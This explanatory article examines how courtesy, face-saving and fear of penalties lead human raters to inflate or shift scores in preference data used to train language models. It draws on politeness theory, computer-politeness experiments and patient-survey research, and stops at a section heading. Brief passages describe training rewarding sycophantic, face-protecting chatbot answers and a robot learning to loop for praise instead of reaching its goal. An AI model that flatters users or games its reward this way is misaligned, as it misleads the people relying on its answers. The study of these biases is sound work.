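# How face-saving norms among human raters distort preference data for model training

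## How human ratings train a model, and what saving face means

Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots, pay people called raters to judge the models' answers, then train the models on those judgments. Suppose a rater privately thinks an answer deserves a 3 on a scale from 1 to 7, but gives it a 5 because a 3 feels harsh. The 5 goes into the training data with nothing to show that she raised it to be kind. In many settings, people soften criticism this way to protect someone's dignity, or "save face", and how much they soften it varies with culture and situation. Researchers have studied parts of the process by which softened scores change a model, but no known study has followed the whole process.

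### From ratings to a trained model

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a model that already writes fluent text because its developers trained it to predict the next word across a very large body of writing. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) points out that this earlier training does not account for what people think of the output. Developers also cannot write down a formula for a good answer, so the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats preference data, meaning recorded human judgments of model outputs, as a proxy for answer quality.

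The procedure runs as follows:

1. The developer gives the model a prompt and draws two or more answers to it. The model chooses its words partly at random, so the answers differ.
2. Raters judge the answers.
3. The developer fits a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would judge any given answer.
4. The developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

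Training uses a reward model because people rate answers slowly. Lodoen and Orchard (2025) explain in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the model automates human judgment, so training can use far more scored answers than any group of raters could supply.

To fit it, developers usually work with pairs. According to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), they often reduce a batch of rankings to pairs with one "chosen" and one "rejected" answer, and drop the information about how far apart the two were. The reward model gives each answer a number, *r*. The usual link between those numbers and the raters' choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It sets the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

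$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The predicted probability that a rater picks response A over response B is the logistic function of A's reward minus B's. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, so about 73 raters in 100 should pick A. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 12 and 11 also give 0.73.

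The training program fits the reward model to the choices raters recorded. For each pair, it computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to the recorded choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. The program then adjusts the reward model to reduce the total penalty, which pushes the rewards of chosen answers up and those of rejected answers down. Because the program uses only the recorded choices, it pushes A's reward up even when a rater who clicked on A privately preferred B.

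The last step is a loop in which the language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training program changes the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers generally subtract a penalty from the score for drifting too far from the starting model, because the language model can otherwise learn to produce odd text that scores well but reads badly. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs, but their calculation is still based on the Bradley–Terry formula.

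Raters must judge answers from the model being trained, so each new version creates new work for them. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists the need for these judgments among the main difficulties. Human ratings are only one source of reward. *A Survey of Large Language Models* describes, for example, how OpenAI used automatic classifiers to check whether GPT-4's answers broke written rules.

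### Forms of judgment

Developers ask for judgments in several forms, and sometimes combine them.

| Form | What the rater does | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Picks the best of two or more answers, with no tie allowed | A chosen answer and one or more rejected ones |
| Graded comparison | Picks the better answer and marks how much better it is | A pair and the size of the gap, which developers often drop |
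| Absolute rating | Gives one answer a score, such as 1 to 7 | A number, or a pair made from two such numbers |
| Thumbs up or down | Approves or disapproves of one answer | A yes or a no |
| Written critique | Describes faults or suggests changes in free text | Prose that someone, or another model, must turn into a signal |

In early work, raters often only selected the best output. Raters may also judge something narrower than overall quality, such as how badly an answer violates a set of rules. Not all raters are paid. Lodoen and Orchard reproduce a ChatGPT screen where ordinary users pick the better of two answers, and they presume that OpenAI trains on these choices.

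The rater in the opening case gave an absolute rating of 5. A reward model can be trained to predict that number directly. The rating can also be used to form a preference pair. If another answer to the same prompt got a 4, the answer she rated becomes the chosen one.

### Face and the cost of criticism

The idea of face is Chinese in origin. The thesis *Facework Differences Between Chinese and American* dates its use to as early as the fourth century BC. The sociologist Erving Goffman drew on Chinese usage in his 1955 essay "On Face-Work". In *Interaction Ritual* (1967), which reprints the essay, he defined face as the positive social value that a person claims through their behavior in an encounter. More loosely, it is a public self-image that other people can respect or damage.

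Goffman's account provides most of what is needed to explain a generous 5. Members of a group expect one another to protect the feelings of the others present, spontaneously and out of sympathy, so a person may soften a judgment without having decided to mislead anyone. Goffman called the result a "working" acceptance, in which people pay "lip service" to judgments they do not hold. He noted that people show more consideration to those with more power and prestige, and quoted a cynical British civil servant who said that nobody need regard a junior clerk's feelings when removing him from his post, whereas a Permanent Secretary's feelings are a principal element in the situation. Consideration for others can also change what people do. Goffman observed that street salesmen know a reluctant customer may buy simply to spare the salesman a scene.

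This theory does not clearly fit a rater alone at a screen. Goffman counts "mediated" contact as a social encounter, but the rule of considerateness as he stated it concerns people who are present, so applying it to a web form is an extrapolation.

In *Politeness*, Brown and Levinson (1987) based a general theory of polite speech on face, which they divided into two desires. Positive face is the desire to have at least some other people approve of what one wants. Negative face is the desire to act without interference. Many ordinary acts damage one or the other, and they called these face-threatening acts. Criticism threatens the hearer's positive face, an order threatens the hearer's negative face, and an apology damages the speaker's own positive face.

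Speakers who must commit such an act can choose how. Pizziconi, in *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language*, summarises the options as a ranking that runs from the bald statement, through various degrees of softening, to avoiding the act altogether. How much softening a speaker picks depends on the weight of the act, *W*, which Brown and Levinson expressed as a sum:

$$W = P + D + R$$

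Here *P* is the hearer's power over the speaker, *D* is the social distance between them, and *R* is how serious an imposition their culture considers the act. The higher the total, the more politeness the theory predicts.

Invented values, with each term running from 1 to 5, show how this would apply to raters. A student scoring a chatbot that her own professor built might face a *P* of 4, a *D* of 1 and an *R* of 2. An anonymous user scoring a distant company's product might face a *P* of 1, a *D* of 4 and the same *R*. Both totals are 7, so the formula does not imply that strangers rate more frankly, because greater distance increases the expected politeness just as greater power does. The theory also assumes that the rater has a hearer to be polite to, and the anonymous user may not have one.

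In conversation, people soften criticism mostly by changing the wording. "Would you mind checking the second step?" carries nearly the same correction as "The second step is wrong." Raters can do the same in a written critique, but a score from 1 to 7 has no wording, so a rater who wants to be gentler has to change the number or skip the item.

### The objection that the scheme is Western

Many linguists, especially those who work on Asian languages, reject Brown and Levinson's claim that their theory of politeness is universal. Leech (2007), in *Politeness*, summarises their argument that the theory puts too much stress on threats to face and assumes individualistic and egalitarian motives, whereas Eastern societies are more group-centred and hierarchical.

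The best-known case is Japanese. Matsumoto (1988), in *Reexamination of the universality of face*, argued that Japanese speakers care less about personal territory than about their position in a group and acceptance by its members. In one of her examples, a speaker who says "Today is Saturday" must choose between at least three forms of the verb (*da*, *desu* or *degozaimasu*) depending on who is listening, although the sentence threatens nobody's face. Another example is *yoroshiku onegai shimasu*, a formula for first meetings that literally asks the other person for favourable treatment and is polite even though it imposes on a stranger. Sachiko Ide similarly argued that much Japanese politeness is "discernment", meaning that speakers use the form that the roles and the setting call for, without strategic calculation. Haugh (2005), in *The importance of "place" in Japanese politeness*,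 proposed replacing positive and negative face, for Japanese, with place, which covers both the group a person belongs to and the rank or role that sets that person apart.

Work on Chinese raises different difficulties. Mao (1994), in *Beyond politeness theory*, held that Chinese face has social and moral meanings outside both of Brown and Levinson's categories. Qi (2017), in *Reconstructing the concept of face in cultural sociology*, found in 154 interviews across seven Chinese cities that people treat face as partly shared. One person's status or conduct can raise or lower another's face, and an individual's act can affect a whole group's. Chen, in *Chinese Politeness*, reports that Brown and Levinson's theory explains how American English speakers answer compliments, while a principle of modesty better explains how Chinese speakers do. Hinze (2012) went furthest and denied that Chinese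 politeness is at all about *mianzi* or *lian*, the two words translated into English as "face".

Defenders reply that the critics have shown differences in the content of face but not in the basic motive. Pizziconi argues that cultures differ in what counts as losing or gaining face and in how openly people must attend to it, but that Japanese speakers have much the same concerns toward one another as anyone else. She reads the greeting formula as a ritual acknowledgement of the other person as a benefactor, not a real request. Another defender, Mayumi Usami, explains the three verb forms by the power term in the theory's formula, since speakers use a more polite verb with a more powerful listener. Haugh answers that this does not explain why a remark about the day of the week should count as a threat at all, and on that point the critics seem to have the stronger argument.

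Leech and Larina take a middle position in *Politeness* that is probably the most useful here. They treat "group culture" and "individualist culture" as positions on a scale, and note that Brown and Levinson themselves expected their principles to apply differently across cultures and subcultures. Their Russian examples also count against any simple ranking of countries from blunt to polite. An English invitation that offers the guest an excuse ("please don't worry if you have other plans") can strike a Russian speaker as insincere, while a more insistent one can seem warm.

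The dispute matters for rating data because the two theories predict different distortions. If Brown and Levinson are right, raters should soften their judgments more when the threat to face is greater, so they would raise a terrible answer's score more than a mediocre one's. If politeness follows roles and settings, as Ide holds, a rater might raise the scores of all of a given developer's answers equally, whatever their quality. These linguists were studying talk, though, and neither prediction comes from evidence about scores. Accounts of Japanese or Chinese face also may not apply to many raters, since half of OpenAI's crowd workers were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, according to a second-hand figure in Lodoen and Orchard.

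### Three reasons for a generous score

For example, three raters might each give a 5 to an answer that praises a user's weak business plan and mentions its main flaw only in passing.

Anna thinks it deserves a 3 but softens her judgment for the model's sake, because she does not like to be harsh with a chatbot that has been so courteous. In *Towards a Sociolinguistics-Based Framework for the Study of Politeness in Human-Computer Interaction*, Bar-Or, Regev and colleagues (2022) review work by Clifford Nass and others in which people hesitated to hurt a computer's feelings, apparently because they had learned the social rule so thoroughly that they applied it where it had no basis. Bar-Or and colleagues doubt that "face" is the right word for what a person grants a machine, and think the concept may be too strong.

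Ben also thinks the answer deserves a 3, but he gives it a higher score because the researcher who recruited him helped to build the system. This is courtesy bias in its ordinary sense, which means giving a more favourable answer than one believes to avoid offending the person who asks or the person being judged. Goffman's account fits Ben much better than it fits Anna.

Carla thinks the answer deserves a 5. She likes the way it spares the user's feelings and would say so to anyone, so her score accurately reflects her preference. A developer may still not want to train on that preference, which seems to be common. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Social Sycophancy* that existing preference datasets reward answers that protect the user's face.

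If *v* is the rater's private judgment and *c* is the courtesy added to it, the recorded score is

$$s = v + c$$

For Anna and Ben, *v* is 3 and *c* is 2. For Carla, *v* is 5 and *c* is zero. The dataset holds only *s*. (Response style, such as a habit of using the upper end of every scale, would add another term unrelated to courtesy.) The remedies depend on the cause. A promise of anonymity might shrink *c* for Ben, but it would not change Carla's score, because she is not hiding anything.

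Carla's case is less clear-cut if the developer asked only whether the answer was accurate. Her 5 is still sincere, but she rated something other than accuracy, so clearer instructions would probably help more than anonymity.

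## Whether raters soften their judgments for the model or for the people behind the task

Of the two raters above, Anna raised her score from 3 to 5 for the chatbot's sake, and Ben raised his for the sake of the researcher who had helped build it. A developer that wants franker scores needs to know which motive is more common, because it can hide its name and staff from raters but not the model they are judging. So far the evidence leans toward Ben's motive. The best-known experiment supporting courtesy toward machines did not replicate, while surveys of clinic patients have found courtesy toward the people behind a service in some places but not in others.

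### Politeness toward a computer

People generally answer more kindly when the person asking is also the person they are judging. A diner may tell the chef that a dry fish was lovely, for example. Nass and colleagues (1999), in *Are people polite to computers?*, tested whether this also happens when a computer asks. The result, which they first published in 1994, helped found the "Computers Are Social Actors" theory, which holds that people automatically apply social rules to computers.

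Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, sets out the procedure. Each participant, a Stanford undergraduate, went through four steps:

1. The computer displayed 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and the student marked how much she already knew about each.
2. The computer gave her a multiple-choice test of 12 questions.
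3. It told her that she had got 8 right, as it told everyone, and displayed praise for its own teaching along the lines of "this computer performed extremely well".
4. She rated the session on 21 items, using adjectives such as "competent", "fun" and "warm".

Some students answered the questionnaire on the computer that had taught them, while others used an identical computer in another room or filled it in on paper. The program had praised itself, so it was obvious which answer would be polite. Otherwise it had few human cues, with no face or voice, and it called itself "this computer", never "I".

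Students who stayed at the same computer gave an average of 5.6, compared with 4.5 from those who moved to the other one. Their answers also varied less, with an average spread of 2.0 per item compared with 2.5. Nass's group took this as another sign of politeness, reasoning that white lies tend to be more alike than honest opinions. A second experiment, with computers that spoke, gave the same pattern.

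Heyselaar repeated the text version with 132 participants at Radboud University in the Netherlands. The average was 5.7 on both the same computer and a different one, and the spread was almost identical (2.2 and 2.1).

The replication deserves more weight than the original, which had only ten people in each group. With groups that small, only a large difference could have been distinguished from chance, and the reported one was roughly one and a half standard deviations. The size of Heyselaar's groups implies a margin of error of about a third of a standard deviation in either direction, which rules out anything close to the original effect but not a small one. If raters' scores on a scale from 1 to 7 had a standard deviation of 1.5, for example, an effect of a third of a standard deviation would be half a point.

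Heyselaar also raises a possibility that would reconcile these results with the theory. People now assume that computers share data over the internet, so participants may have thought the first computer would see what they typed into the second, and been polite on both. The averages are compatible with this, since both are close to the score that Nass's polite group gave, but they are equally compatible with the Dutch students rating the program honestly. Heyselaar left out the paper questionnaire, which could have helped separate the two explanations because participants would not expect the first computer to see answers written on paper.

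If human cues bring out politeness, robots should draw more of it than desktop computers. At the Bundeswehr University Munich, 107 students each talked for about a minute and a half with Pepper, a humanoid robot that gestured and chatted about colours under the control of a hidden operator. The students then rated Pepper aloud to Pepper, to a different robot or to a tablet computer. On a five-point likability scale, the average ratings were 3.05 when given to Pepper, 2.78 to the other robot and 3.09 to the tablet. None of the differences was statistically significant. The gap between the two robots is in the direction the theory predicts, and with about 36 people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. But the ratings were highest with the tablet, where the theory predicts the least politeness.

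Even the original result would imply that raters show the model little courtesy in much paid rating work. A rater who reads two answers on a contractor's website and clicks on the better one is like the student who moved to the other room, since she does not give her rating to the model she is judging. Chatbot users who press thumbs up or down in the conversation window, and raters who chat with a model and score it on the same screen, are closer to the same-computer group.

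### Whether chatbots revive the effect

Heyselaar explains the failed replication by proposing that people treat machines socially only while the machines are new to them. In the early 1990s, few people had ever had anything like a conversation with a computer. Heyselaar applies the same explanation to other experiments, in which people responded socially to a talking navigation system in 2005 and to a lost robot asking for help in 2016, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. This is not very convincing, because it depends on deciding, after the result is known, how new each machine was. For example, it is hard to see why a chatbot was already familiar in 2003 when a talking navigation system was still new two years later.

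Age offers a somewhat better test. The preprint *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports that people aged 18 to 29 no longer show the effect, while older adults do, particularly those aged 43 to 51. This is consistent with Heyselaar's null result, since those participants were 23 on average. The preprint attributes the difference to younger people having grown used to social signals from computers. Comparing age groups at a single time cannot establish this, because older people may just be politer to everything, or politer in questionnaires. If the finding holds, raters' ages would affect their scores, and developers that hire mostly young raters would have less reason to worry about raters softening scores for the model.

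Language models might also revive any politeness that depends on a technology being new. Petrasch and Jucks (2026), in *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, argue that the theory should apply to chatbots because they are still an emerging technology and give off stronger social cues than desktop computers could. Their experiment tested a related question, whether people expect a chatbot to recognise sarcasm. In one scenario, a chatbot tells a student that the cafeteria is open, she finds the doors locked, and she replies, "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria." The 327 student participants tended to expect the chatbot to recognise the sarcasm and respond to it, although the sentence was spoken neutrally and the chatbot had no way of knowing the doors were locked. People who credit a chatbot with that much understanding might also want to spare its feelings,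 but the participants were not asked to rate anything. Two thirds of them also described their experience with chatbots as extensive or very extensive, so any politeness that comes from novelty may already have worn off.

Records of what people type are consistent with this. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified users' tone across 250,000 conversations with AI and found it blunt in 81.5% of them, meaning terse, unsoftened commands. Another 11.6% were neutral, 5.6% polite, 0.9% rude and 0.4% deferential. Politeness also seems to depend on how far a conversation has gone. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) found that users rarely said "please" in their first message, used it more a little later and then less again, while thanks became more common up to the fourth turn. The paper suggests that people start out as if using a search engine and then slip into habits from human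 conversation. In that case, a rater who has talked with a model for several turns would be more likely to behave like Anna than one who sees a single answer.

This evidence doesn't settle how people score, because someone who makes curt requests may still soften their ratings. But it does make it harder to believe that most users feel they owe a chatbot much consideration.

A small change to the interface can alter what users think of a chatbot. *Is It Good to Say "Thank You" to ChatGPT?* describes a chat program that suggested replies for users to send. Users who chose a suggested thank-you reported that the chatbot had followed their instructions and made an effort, and they became more willing to use chatbots often. People who have just thanked someone may come to believe that the help was good. That would raise their private judgment, *v* in the previous section's notation, whereas courtesy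 adds *c* to *v* without changing it. Telling raters to be honest would not undo a change in *v*. Developers might do better to collect ratings before users say thank you or goodbye.

The most direct test would have people work with a language model and then score it. Half would give their score in the chat when the model itself asks for it, and half would give it on a separate form from an unrelated organisation. No such test is known, so Anna's case rests on evidence about older machines.

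### Praise for machines that learn

Raters know, or can guess, that their feedback will train the model, which was not true of people using Nass's tutor. Research on teaching robots and game-playing programs comes closer to this situation. In a method called TAMER, a person watches a program act and marks its behaviour as good or bad. The program learns to predict that feedback, much as a reward model does, and picks the actions it predicts the person will approve of.

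*Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025) reports that people who train machines by giving feedback usually praise more than they criticise. It cites an experiment by Knox and Stone in which 17% of the people training a program to play Tetris kept giving positive feedback even though it played terribly.

Too much praise can ruin the training. Suppose that a robot gets a point for every step, because its trainer is always encouraging, and that it counts each later point at 99% of the one before. Walking straight to the goal in ten steps is then worth less than walking in circles for ever:

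$$\sum_{t=0}^{9} 0.99^t \approx 9.6 \qquad\qquad \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} 0.99^t = 100$$

Researchers call such a loop a positive reward circuit. A language model usually gets one score for a finished answer, so it can't accumulate reward in quite this way, but the example shows that a trainer's kind feedback can teach a machine to fail.

Eggers and colleagues tested whether a cute robot gets even more praise. A tablet on top of the robot showed either a face with large eyes and a high forehead or a plainer one. Fourteen people watched recordings of the robot picking up and moving a toy, and pressed one key for good and another for bad. Half the recordings showed clear successes or near misses, and half showed failures. The ratio of positive to negative presses averaged 2.65 for the cute face and 1.71 for the plain one, but with so few people the difference could be chance (*p* = 0.061). Some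 participants encouraged both robots, and a comment that the robot "is trying his best" is about the closest thing in this literature to Anna's reasoning.

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan and a different group, including Ho, offer another explanation for generous feedback, which is that trainers may be rewarding improvement. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones. After every step, the worker moved a slider between −50, which meant punishment up to a mild electric shock, and 50, which meant praise and treats.

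The workers did not know that the dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. For two rounds it behaved badly, tolerably or well, depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the same tolerable route, which avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary. The feedback on the first step of that round was as follows:

| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Median feedback | Mean feedback |
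|---|---|---|
| Bad | 24 | 9.8 |
| Tolerable | −23.5 | −18.3 |
| Good | −18 | −10.8 |

Workers tended to praise a step when the dog had been performing badly and punish the same step in the other dogs. This is a sensible way to teach, since the praise tells a poor learner that it is improving, but it can look like politeness to anyone who sees only the scores.

Improvement probably does not explain all the results. It does not explain why some people kept praising the hopeless Tetris player, unless they saw progress that others missed, and it does not fit the robot recordings very well, because that robot was not learning. Still, the dog experiment gives a second reason to doubt Anna's view. Workers who had watched the dog take a tolerable route twice gave it a median of −23.5 when it started on that route again. People who penalize a cartoon dog for failing to improve are unlikely to feel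 a general duty to be nice to machines.

For language models, the two explanations predict different errors. If raters are being polite, a bad answer should get an inflated score whatever came before it. If they reward improvement, a mediocre answer should score higher after a run of terrible ones and lower after a run of good ones. A developer could check this by shuffling the order of the answers.

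### Courtesy toward the people who ask

The students who talked to Pepper also reported, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much they had thought about people while rating it. Their answers averaged 2.54 for the programmer and 3.30 for "the human behind the machine." Some of the courtesy that users show a machine may therefore be meant for its makers.

The best evidence on courtesy toward people comes from health surveys. Researchers often ask patients about their care in "exit interviews", held at the clinic just after a visit. Jiwani, Mutua and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing courtesy reporting bias in facility-based surveys on person-centred maternity care*, explain that patients who are still surrounded by staff may hold back complaints, and may mistake the researchers for staff. The Guttmacher Institute, a reproductive health research organisation, calls courtesy bias the most serious problem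 with exit interviews, especially when patients believe the interviewer works for the clinic.

Satisfaction scores in these interviews are often too high to be useful. The World Bank's *Pitfalls of Patient Satisfaction Surveys and How to Avoid Them* describes a Nigerian study in which at least 90% of patients agreed with each of 20 favourable statements about their clinic. Missing drugs, missing equipment and a lack of electricity made no visible difference to the scores. *Measurement, determinants and outcomes of maternal care satisfaction in Nigeria* notes that mothers in rich countries, where care is better, also report high satisfaction.

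Politeness is only one possible cause of favourable ratings, because the wording of a question can also affect them. In *Bias in patient satisfaction surveys*, Dunsch, Evans and colleagues gave more than 2,200 Nigerian patients either favourable statements, such as "The health facility is clean", or unfavourable ones, such as "The health facility is dirty". Measured satisfaction was 95% with the favourable wording and 87% with the unfavourable wording. For laboratory fees, 88% agreed that the fees were reasonable, but only 69% disagreed that they were too expensive.

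People sometimes cite this experiment as evidence of courtesy, but it mostly measures acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with whatever statement one hears. A patient who wanted to protect the clinic would agree that it was clean and disagree that it was dirty, so she would look satisfied either way. A simple model makes the point. Let a share *a* of patients agree with everything, and let a share *t* of the rest report that they are satisfied. The two wordings then give

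$$a + (1-a)\,t = 0.95 \qquad\qquad (1-a)\,t = 0.87$$

Subtracting one from the other gives *a* = 0.08, and so *t* is about 0.95. In other words, if 8% of patients agree with everything, that accounts for the entire effect of the wording, and 95% of the others still say that they are satisfied. Courtesy could be inflating that 95%, and changing the wording would not reveal it. (The model treats the statements as exact opposites, which is generous. Someone can think a fee neither reasonable nor too expensive.)

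To detect courtesy, researchers have to change who asks the questions or where they ask them. Das and Sohnesen (2006) varied the location in a study in Paraguay, *Patient satisfaction, doctor effort, and interview location*. They observed 2,271 consultations and interviewed the patients as they left. For 64 of the clinics and hospitals, they also interviewed people at home who had visited within the past week. The patients interviewed at home were significantly less satisfied, and the World Bank puts the difference at 40%. Courtesy may not explain all of this difference, because some patients interviewed at home may have had several days to notice that their medicine wasn't working.

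A survey of 2,807 family-planning clients in Pakistan gave a messier answer. *Does courtesy bias affect how clients report on objective and subjective measures* (2018) compared interviews at the place of treatment with interviews at home within three days:

- In clinics run by a charity, the odds of a better report on how staff had treated the client, and on the information they gave, were about twice as high on site as at home. Satisfaction scores did not differ.
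- In small private centres that worked with the charity, clients gave more favourable answers on site about both the service and their satisfaction.
- In temporary outreach camps, clients reported worse service on site than at home.

The camps are hard to reconcile with a simple explanation based on courtesy. One guess is that camps are more anonymous. A camp saw 30 to 50 clients a day, while the clinics and centres typically saw one or two, so clinic staff had given each client their full attention and would easily recognise her complaint. Staff may also treat patients better when they notice interviewers in the building, in which case the kinder reports would be true.

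Jiwani and colleagues found no courtesy bias when they surveyed women from poor districts of Nairobi and Lusaka who had recently given birth. They surveyed some women in person at a health facility and others by phone one to two weeks after discharge. The researchers converted the women's answers to 30 questions about dignity, communication and support into a score out of 100. The average in Nairobi was 70.2 at the facility and 69.3 by phone, and in Lusaka it was 56.8 at the facility and 57.5 by phone.

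This null result is more informative than many. The researchers designed the surveys to detect differences of 4.2 points in Nairobi and 3.6 in Lusaka, and after they adjusted for differences between the groups, the margins of error allowed for a bias of only about 3 points in either city. However, the researchers assumed that women would be frank on the phone. The same research team had recruited those women at the facility, so some may have been polite both times, just as Heyselaar's participants may have been polite to both computers.

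Neither privacy nor the type of question explains why Nairobi and Lusaka were different. Interviewers there found the most private spot available and asked how often particular things had happened, which leaves less room for kindness than asking whether a patient was satisfied. But the interviews in Pakistan were private too, and in the charity's clinics the answers to factual questions shifted while the satisfaction scores did not. At most, these surveys support the conclusion that courtesy bias toward a service provider exists in some settings, can be large, and does not always appear, even where patients are poor and depend on the provider.

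No comparable survey of raters is known, so applying this to them takes some judgment. The situation closest to an exit interview is that of a rater who works in the developer's office or knows the engineers, like Ben. Courtesy should be weaker for a rater who works through a contractor and does not know whose model she is judging, because she has nobody in particular to offend. She may still want to please the contractor, but the contractor did not write the answers and has no obvious reason to mind a low score.

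### Human and computer interviewers

Rating tasks also differ from exit interviews in that raters usually answer questions on a web form. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, tested how differently people behave when they think they are interacting with a machine. Forty California students took part in a mock job interview over loudspeakers. All heard the same recorded voice, which the researchers had distorted so that it could pass for either a person or a machine. Half the students believed they were talking to a person and half to an artificially intelligent program.

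Students tried harder to impress an interviewer they believed was human. They smiled during 13% of the questions when they thought the interviewer was human and 8% when they thought it was a computer, and they filled silences during 47% and 28%, respectively. But their ratings of the interviewer did not clearly differ between the two cases. Getting the job led students to rate the interviewer as more likeable, sociable and expert, whether or not they believed it was human.

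The behaviour fits the idea that a computer puts people under less social pressure. The ratings are weaker evidence about courtesy than they may appear, because the experimenter handed out the questionnaire on paper, so the interviewer never asked to be rated, and the groups were small enough to miss a moderate difference. The effect of getting the job is still relevant to chatbots. People seem to think better of whoever, or whatever, has just approved of them, and a chatbot's answer can approve of the person who rates it.

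### The rater's own face and the fear of a penalty

A rater may also soften a score to protect herself. Dana, for example, might have to judge an explanation of tax law that she only half follows. She suspects it is wrong, but a 5 is safer than a low score, which she may have to justify when she could be the one who has misunderstood. *Measurement, determinants and outcomes of maternal care satisfaction in Nigeria* notes that people may distort their answers when they know the answers reflect on them. In Goffman's terms, Dana is protecting her own face, and she would do the same if she knew that neither the model nor its makers cared what she wrote.

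Her motive could also be financial. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, for instance, a client can reject finished work and withhold payment. Suppose Dana earns $0.50 per item, and the client rejects any score too far from the average of the other raters. She thinks an item deserves a 3 but expects most raters to give it a 5. If she puts the chance of rejection at 40% for a 3 and 5% for a 4, her expected loss is $0.20 for the honest 3 and $0.025 for the 4. Any check that compares raters with one another creates some incentive of this kind.

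According to *Psychometric and qualitative assessment of the Client Satisfaction Questionnaire-8 (CSQ-8)*, patients who depend on a small number of services may be similarly reluctant to criticise them, for fear of losing access to care. A rater who depends on one platform for her income is in a comparable position, although that is an inference from patients to workers. Jiwani and colleagues count both fear of offending the staff and fear of repercussions as sources of "courtesy reporting bias". Grouping the two fears may not matter much in a survey of care, since both make the clinic look better than it is.

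For rating data the difference matters more, because a penalty does not always push scores up. Courtesy makes a rater kinder. Fear makes her give whatever score she thinks the checker wants. If the checker rewards agreement, she will move toward the score she expects from others, and that means marking down an answer she privately likes more than they do. If the platform has warned her that she is too lenient, she may become harsher than she believes is fair. The earlier formula needs another term:

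$$s = v + c + f$$

Here *f* is the adjustment the rater makes to avoid a penalty, and unlike *c*, it can easily be negative. For Dana, *v* is 3, *c* is 0 and *f* is 1, so she records a 4.

A developer could run an experiment to separate courtesy toward the model's makers from fear of losing pay. Some raters would know who built the model and others would not. Within each group, the developer would guarantee payment to half of the raters and make it depend on review for the rest. If scores are lower among raters who do not know whose model it is, courtesy was raising them. If scores differ in either direction when payment is guaranteed, fear of losing pay was affecting them.

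Anonymity might make Ben franker, but it would not have that effect on Dana if the platform still linked every score to her account and used those scores to decide whether to pay her.

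## What survey research has measured about rating habits across countries

Anna, Ben and Dana each change a score for a reason connected with the task. People also bring general habits to any rating scale, called response styles, such as agreeing readily or avoiding the ends of the scale. Survey researchers have compared these habits across dozens of countries, and their work is the largest body of evidence on how culture affects ratings. People in poorer and more collectivist countries tend to agree more with survey statements. But agreeing with a statement is different from being kind, so these studies are weaker evidence about face-saving than they may seem.

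### How researchers compute response styles

To measure acquiescence, or agreement regardless of content, researchers need statements that point in opposite directions. Van Dijk, Datema and colleagues (2009), in *Acquiescence and Extremity in Cross-National Surveys*, took positively and negatively worded statements separately, subtracted each person's disagreements from their agreements, and averaged the two results:

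$$A = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{agree}_{+} - \text{disagree}_{+}}{n_{+}} + \frac{\text{agree}_{-} - \text{disagree}_{-}}{n_{-}}\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of statements with each wording. The index is 1 for someone who agrees with everything and −1 for someone who disagrees with everything. Extreme responding is the share of answers at either end of the scale, again averaged over the two wordings. Midpoint responding is the share in the middle category and can be averaged the same way.

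Suppose three raters judge the same chatbot answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ben, as before, thinks the answer is poor but wants to spare the feelings of the researcher who helped build the chatbot.

| | Emma | Ben | George |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This answer is helpful" | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| "This answer is accurate" | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| "This answer is harmful" | 4 | 2 | 3 |
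| "This answer is misleading" | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| **Acquiescence** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Extreme responding** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Midpoint responding** | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Emma agrees with all four statements, although they contradict one another, so she gets the highest possible acquiescence score. Ben agrees with both compliments and disagrees with both criticisms, so his answers cancel out and his score is zero.

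### Why agreeing is different from being kind

Changing a question's wording, as in the Nigerian clinic experiment, reveals acquiescence (the tendency to agree with whatever is asked) but not courtesy, because a courteous rater is lenient under either wording. If a safety form asks whether answers are harmful, an acquiescent rater will report too much harm and a courteous rater too little.

Fischer, Fontaine and colleagues (2009), in *An Examination of Acquiescent Response Styles in Cross-Cultural Research*, similarly distinguish acquiescence, which is agreement regardless of what a statement means, from socially desirable responding, which depends on the meaning. A well-balanced index of acquiescence therefore doesn't measure courtesy, and a country full of people like Ben could score zero on it.

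The next table shows how each habit would move a rater's agreement away from her private opinion.

| Habit | Harmful answer, "This is helpful" | Harmful answer, "This is harmful" | Excellent answer, "This is helpful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | Up | Up | Up, if there is room |
| Courtesy | Up | Down | Up, if there is room |
| Midpoint responding | Up | Down | Down |
| Extreme responding | Down | Up | Up, if there is room |

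Midpoint responding is the response style a developer could most easily mistake for courtesy, because both raise the scores of bad answers whichever way the question is worded. But a courteous rater has no reason to mark down an excellent answer, while a rater who avoids the ends of the scale will give it a 4 instead of a 5.

None of this separates Ben's courtesy from sincere approval like Carla's.

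### Which countries agree more

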